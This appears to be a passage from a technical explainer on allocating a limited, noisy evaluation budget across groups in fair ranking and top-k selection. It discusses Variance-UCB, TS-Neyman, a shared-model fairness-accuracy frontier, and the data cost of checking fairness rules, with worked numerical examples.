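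The increase in mean error also depends on the size of the noisier group. With noise of 1 and 2, the increase is largest when the noisier group holds about 35% of the items, and is then only 8%. If that group holds 1% of the items, the increase is 0.6%, because evaluating so few items many times uses little of the budget. But when the noise ratio is very large, the mean error can approach 1/s times the minimum, where s is the noisier group's share of the items, so a tiny group that is nearly impossible to evaluate could use almost the whole budget.

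### Learning the noise along the way

An employer rarely knows the noise in advance, and relying on a small pilot to estimate it for each group can lead the employer to divide the remaining evaluations badly. Suppose an auditor is measuring how often a model makes mistakes, and the true rate in one group is 2%. A pilot of two cases from that group contains no mistakes 96% of the time. The auditor would then estimate the noise as zero and conclude that the group needs no further checks.

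Two recent algorithms avoid this by accounting for uncertainty in the noise estimates. Both estimate group averages rather than rankings, but the way they divide the budget also applies to ranking.

#### Variance-UCB

Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub's algorithm, Variance-UCB, uses an *upper confidence bound*, a deliberately high estimate of a group's noise that comes down as evidence accumulates. At each step, the algorithm picks the group with the largest value of

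(upper bound on the noise)^(2q/(q+2)) / (number of evaluations so far).

A group with few evaluations has a high bound and a small divisor, so the algorithm soon evaluates it again. To equalise errors, the employer sets the power to 2. If the bounds are 1.5 for A and 3 for B after ten evaluations each, squaring each bound and dividing by ten gives 0.225 for A and 0.9 for B. B has the higher value, so it gets the next evaluation.

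Aznag and colleagues compare the result with the best division for someone who knows the noise. For normally distributed noise, the relative excess in the worst group's variance is at most about

2√3 × √(G log T/T),

where G is the number of groups and T the total number of evaluations. This leaves out terms that vanish faster. With two groups, the limit is about 5% at 100,000 evaluations and 1.8% at a million. For Neyman's goal, the corresponding limits are about 1% and 0.1%. Equal error is harder to reach because a small shortfall in one group's evaluations immediately raises the largest error, whereas the average hardly changes near its minimum.

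Earlier algorithms for the equal-error goal had much weaker guarantees. For a broad class of noise distributions, the best previous limit grew without bound as any group's noise approached zero. Aznag and colleagues removed this dependence, resolving a question that had been open since 2011.

Using the algorithm for a ranking requires two changes. The divisor must be the number of evaluations per item, because the original algorithm would, with equal noise, give 20 B items as many evaluations in total as 80 A items. The employer must also estimate the noise from repeated evaluations of the same item, not from the spread between applicants. The published guarantee doesn't cover this modified version.

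#### TS-Neyman

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, use random draws instead of upper bounds. If group h has Nₕ members and nₕ observations so far, one more observation reduces the variance of the estimated overall average in proportion to

Nₕ²σₕ² / (nₕ(nₕ + 1)).

When the noise is known, always choosing the group with the largest reduction gives the best possible division at every budget. In TS-Neyman, σₕ² is unknown, so at each step the algorithm draws a plausible value for each group from a probability distribution based on the data so far. A group with few observations has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and is chosen again. Morikawa and colleagues prove that the division converges to Neyman's and that the variance approaches the lowest possible.

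The algorithm was tested on two simulated populations of 100,000, each with five groups of 1,000 to 50,000 members, using budgets of 100 to 2,000 observations. It was also tested on a collection of real online comments, to estimate how often a classifier made mistakes. The table shows the mean squared error relative to Neyman allocation with known noise, which is set to 1.

| Method | Simulated losses | Simulated yes-or-no errors | Real comments |
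|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 1.01–1.03 | 0.99–1.14 | 0.90–1.08 |
| Same number from every group | 1.36–1.42 | 1.36–1.49 | 1.01–1.21 |
| Pilot, then fixed division | 2.2–3.9 | 3.8–38 | 1.3–16 |
| Largest estimated reduction at each step | 1.7–2.4 | 4.7–79 | 1.8–34 |

The two methods that treated early noise estimates as accurate did worse than ignoring the noise. On the real comments, the ideal division used 703 of the 2,000 labels on the fifth of comments the classifier was least confident about. TS-Neyman used 695 labels on them, and the method in the last row used 1,506.

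TS-Neyman is designed to minimize overall variance, not to equalize errors across groups. Morikawa and colleagues warn that this can leave little of the budget for groups with low variance or low weight, and recommend a minimum number of observations per group. In their simulated losses, Neyman allocation with a budget of 100 gives the largest group about 34 observations and the smallest about three. The smallest group's average then has 14 times the standard error of the largest group's.

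Small groups do not have this problem in a ranking, because every item needs its own evaluations and group size cancels out. But noisier groups still have larger errors under Neyman's rule, so Variance-UCB with a power of 2 is the better starting point for the proportional target.

### One model for both groups

In the cases so far, evaluations of one group have improved only that group's scores, but when both groups share a scoring model, the evaluations affect both. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* studies a shared linear model for two groups. It notes that American law on lending and hiring discourages separate models for different groups.

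The *frontier* is the set of models that nobody can improve on for one group without raising the other group's error or widening the gap between them. In the typical case, a weight λ between 0 and 1 picks a point on it by minimising

λ × (error in the first group) + (1 − λ) × (error in the second group).

Error here means average squared prediction error. The employer could reach the chosen point exactly with unlimited data, but a model fitted to limited data has a somewhat higher weighted error. The question is how to divide the training examples to minimize this excess.

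If the employer already knows how applicants' characteristics vary within each group, for example from a large file of applications without outcomes, the best division of examples closely resembles Neyman's. A group gets more examples if it has a higher weight, noisier outcomes or more varied characteristics. If the noise is 1 in group A and 2 in group B, characteristics are equally varied, and B has a weight of 0.2, then B gets a third of the examples, as in the Neyman row above. With equal weights, B gets two-thirds.

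If the employer has to learn about the characteristics from the same small sample, there is a second source of error. This error grows with the square of the difference between the two groups' ideal models, and it is smallest when the groups' samples are the same size. In the paper's simulations, the best division of the sample moved towards an equal split as the groups became more different.

Equal samples still do not guarantee equal errors, because the same sampling error raises a group's errors more when its characteristics vary more. When the employer knows how the characteristics vary and both groups vary in the same way, limited data raises their expected errors by the same amount, even if one group supplied far more examples. Under a shared model, moving evaluations from A to B may therefore do little to close a gap. No amount of data can remove a gap that exists at the chosen point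 on the frontier. To remove it, the employer would have to change the weight or use more informative characteristics.

A small overall loss can also accompany a large shift in error between the groups. Near the best weighted model, a small change in the model raises one group's error and lowers the other's, and the two effects almost cancel in the weighted sum. The overall loss therefore shrinks as 1/n, where n is the sample size, while the typical shift for a single group shrinks only as 1/√n. With 100 times as much data, the overall loss is a hundredth as large, but the shift is still a tenth as large. For large samples with simple patterns of characteristics, the paper proves that a given group ends up better off than intended almost half the time, while the other group ends up worse off.

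The paper also bounds the distance between the intended and actual pairs of errors for all weights at once. An employer can therefore compare several fitted models before choosing a weight and still rely on the bound. For large samples, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂. With 10,000 A examples and 100 B examples, this sum is 0.11. Quadrupling the A examples lowers it only to 0.105, while quadrupling the B examples lowers it to 0.06.

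### Adding, moving or discarding evaluations

An employer with errors of 1 in A and 2 in B can close the gap in three ways:

| Change | Evaluations used per A item | Evaluations used per B item | Error in both groups | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add evaluations of B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Move evaluations from A to B | 0.625 | 2.5 | 1.265 | 1 |
| Discard evaluations of A | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

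Adding evaluations leaves group A's scores as accurate as before, but it takes 60% more evaluations. If the employer used the larger budget to minimise the mean error instead, the mean would be 0.93 rather than 1, which is 7% lower. Meeting the target is therefore still less accurate overall than the best use of that budget, although nobody's score is less accurate than at the start.

Moving evaluations from A to B raises A's error by 26% and lowers B's by 37%. Members of A can object, but their loss makes a real improvement in B's scores possible. Whether this is fair depends on the claims to accuracy or care discussed earlier.

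Discarding evaluations doubles A's error without making any B score more accurate, a form of levelling down that few defenders of equality want. In a ranking, it can also harm group B, because a B applicant's place depends partly on how accurately the employer has scored the A applicants. Discarding evaluations raises the noise in the difference between an A score and a B score from √(1 + 4), or 2.24, to √(4 + 4), or 2.83, so more of the deserving B applicants fall below weaker A applicants.

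Improving the evaluations can be cheaper than any of these changes. Halving the noise in group B through better assessor training would have the same effect as quadrupling the number of evaluations. Reducing the noise from 2 to 1.5 would lower the overall accuracy lost by meeting the proportional target from 7% to 2%.

If prejudice rather than noise causes the gap, correcting it can also improve overall accuracy. However, *Fair Pairs* reports that Fairness-Aware PageRank loses accuracy when there is little bias.

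### From score errors to top-k mistakes

The gap in errors between groups is usually smaller in the ranking than in the scores, because applicants compete across groups. If the noise is 1 for A's scores and 2 for B's, the noise in a comparison is 1.41 between two A applicants, 2.24 between an A and a B applicant, and 2.83 between two B applicants. Averaged over all possible rivals in the 80:20 pool, it is 1.58 for an A applicant and 2.35 for a B applicant, a ratio of about 1.5, although B's scores are twice as noisy.

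A top-k list makes a bigger difference, because errors far from the cut-off hardly matter.

Suppose every deserving applicant is half a point above a fixed cut-off. As before, 80% of them are in A, with noise of 1, and 20% are in B, with noise of 2. The employer selects everyone whose average evaluation is above the cut-off. The table shows the share of deserving applicants the employer excludes. The numbers of evaluations are now actual, not relative.

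| Average evaluations per applicant | Equal numbers: A | Equal numbers: B | Equal numbers: overall | Equal score errors: both groups | Lowest possible overall | Evaluations per B applicant for each one per A applicant at that minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 31% | 18.9% | 21.5% | 18.7% | 0.6 |
| 16 | 2% | 16% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 1.8 |
| 64 | 0.003% | 2% | 0.46% | 0.08% | 0.06% | 3.1 |

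With four evaluations per applicant, evaluating group B less often than group A produces the fewest exclusions, because an extra evaluation of a B applicant is so noisy that it barely changes the decision. An employer who cares only about the number of mistakes would therefore evaluate the harder-to-judge group less. Equalizing errors conflicts with overall accuracy here, even though giving B more evaluations would lower the mean score error.

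With 64 evaluations, the conflict nearly disappears. Almost all the exclusions that remain with equal numbers of evaluations are in group B, so moving evaluations to that group removes about five-sixths of them. As the budget grows, the best ratio rises towards 4, the ratio that equalises score errors. Real applicants are at different distances from the cut-off, so both situations can occur in one pool.

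Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *A Simple and General Approach to top-k Selection*, reach a similar result for a wide range of settings. They measure the quality of a list by its *expected opportunity cost*, the expected difference between the total true score of the best k items and that of the chosen ones. By this measure, missing an excellent applicant counts for more than missing a borderline one.

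Their algorithm places a threshold between the likely winners and the likely losers. It then sends each batch of evaluations to the items that could plausibly be on either side, giving priority to those for which a mistake would be expensive. With normally distributed noise and a suitable threshold, an item's long-run share of the evaluations is proportional to

(noise)² / (distance from the threshold)².

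An applicant 0.1 points from the threshold gets 100 times as many evaluations as an equally noisy applicant one point away. Two applicants at the same distance get evaluations in proportion to the square of their noise, so their scores are equally accurate. Goldberger and Rudi prove that, with one version of the threshold, the expected opportunity cost given the data falls exponentially at a rate at least half the best possible. For this, the algorithm needs to know how noisy each applicant's evaluations are, but it doesn't need group labels.

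A group's average score error is a poor measure of how such an algorithm treats the group. If most of a group's members are far below the cut-off, the algorithm will evaluate them only briefly and leave large errors in their scores. Lowering that average would take evaluations away from borderline applicants in both groups and use them on people who have no chance of a place.

Cai, Garg and colleagues (2019) report similar evidence from lending in *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition*, which studies lenders who can pay to screen some applicants further before deciding. Screening is most useful for applicants at the margin, where new information could change the decision. Screening these applicants improved the lenders' results on both synthetic and real data. It could also substantially improve the allocation when there was social value in lending to groups the lender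 initially knew little about, such as people without credit scores.

### The cost of checking

*The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies organisations that choose among policies, such as triage rules in a hospital, and want the outcomes of different groups to differ by no more than a set tolerance. It distinguishes the performance an organisation gives up to meet this requirement from the number of observations the organisation needs to find the best policy that meets it.

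The second cost can be high even when the first is zero. As a policy's true gap approaches the tolerance, the number of observations needed to confirm that it passes grows with the inverse square of the difference between them. If an employer tolerates a gap of 0.10 in per-member error, confirming that a policy passes takes roughly 25 times as many observations when its true gap is 0.09 as when it is 0.05, because the margin is a fifth as large.

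The choice of measure also affects how much data is needed to check a rule. If two groups' outcomes have the same normal distribution except for a constant shift, their means and their 95th percentiles differ by the same amount, so a rule about either would permit the same policies. But the formula that Liu and colleagues derive implies that checking the 95th percentile takes about 4.5 times as many observations as checking the mean, and checking the 99th takes about 14 times as many. The proportional target is about averages, so it is one of the rules that take less data to check. A rule that limited the largest errors within each group would protect individuals better, but an employer would need far more data to confirm that it was met.
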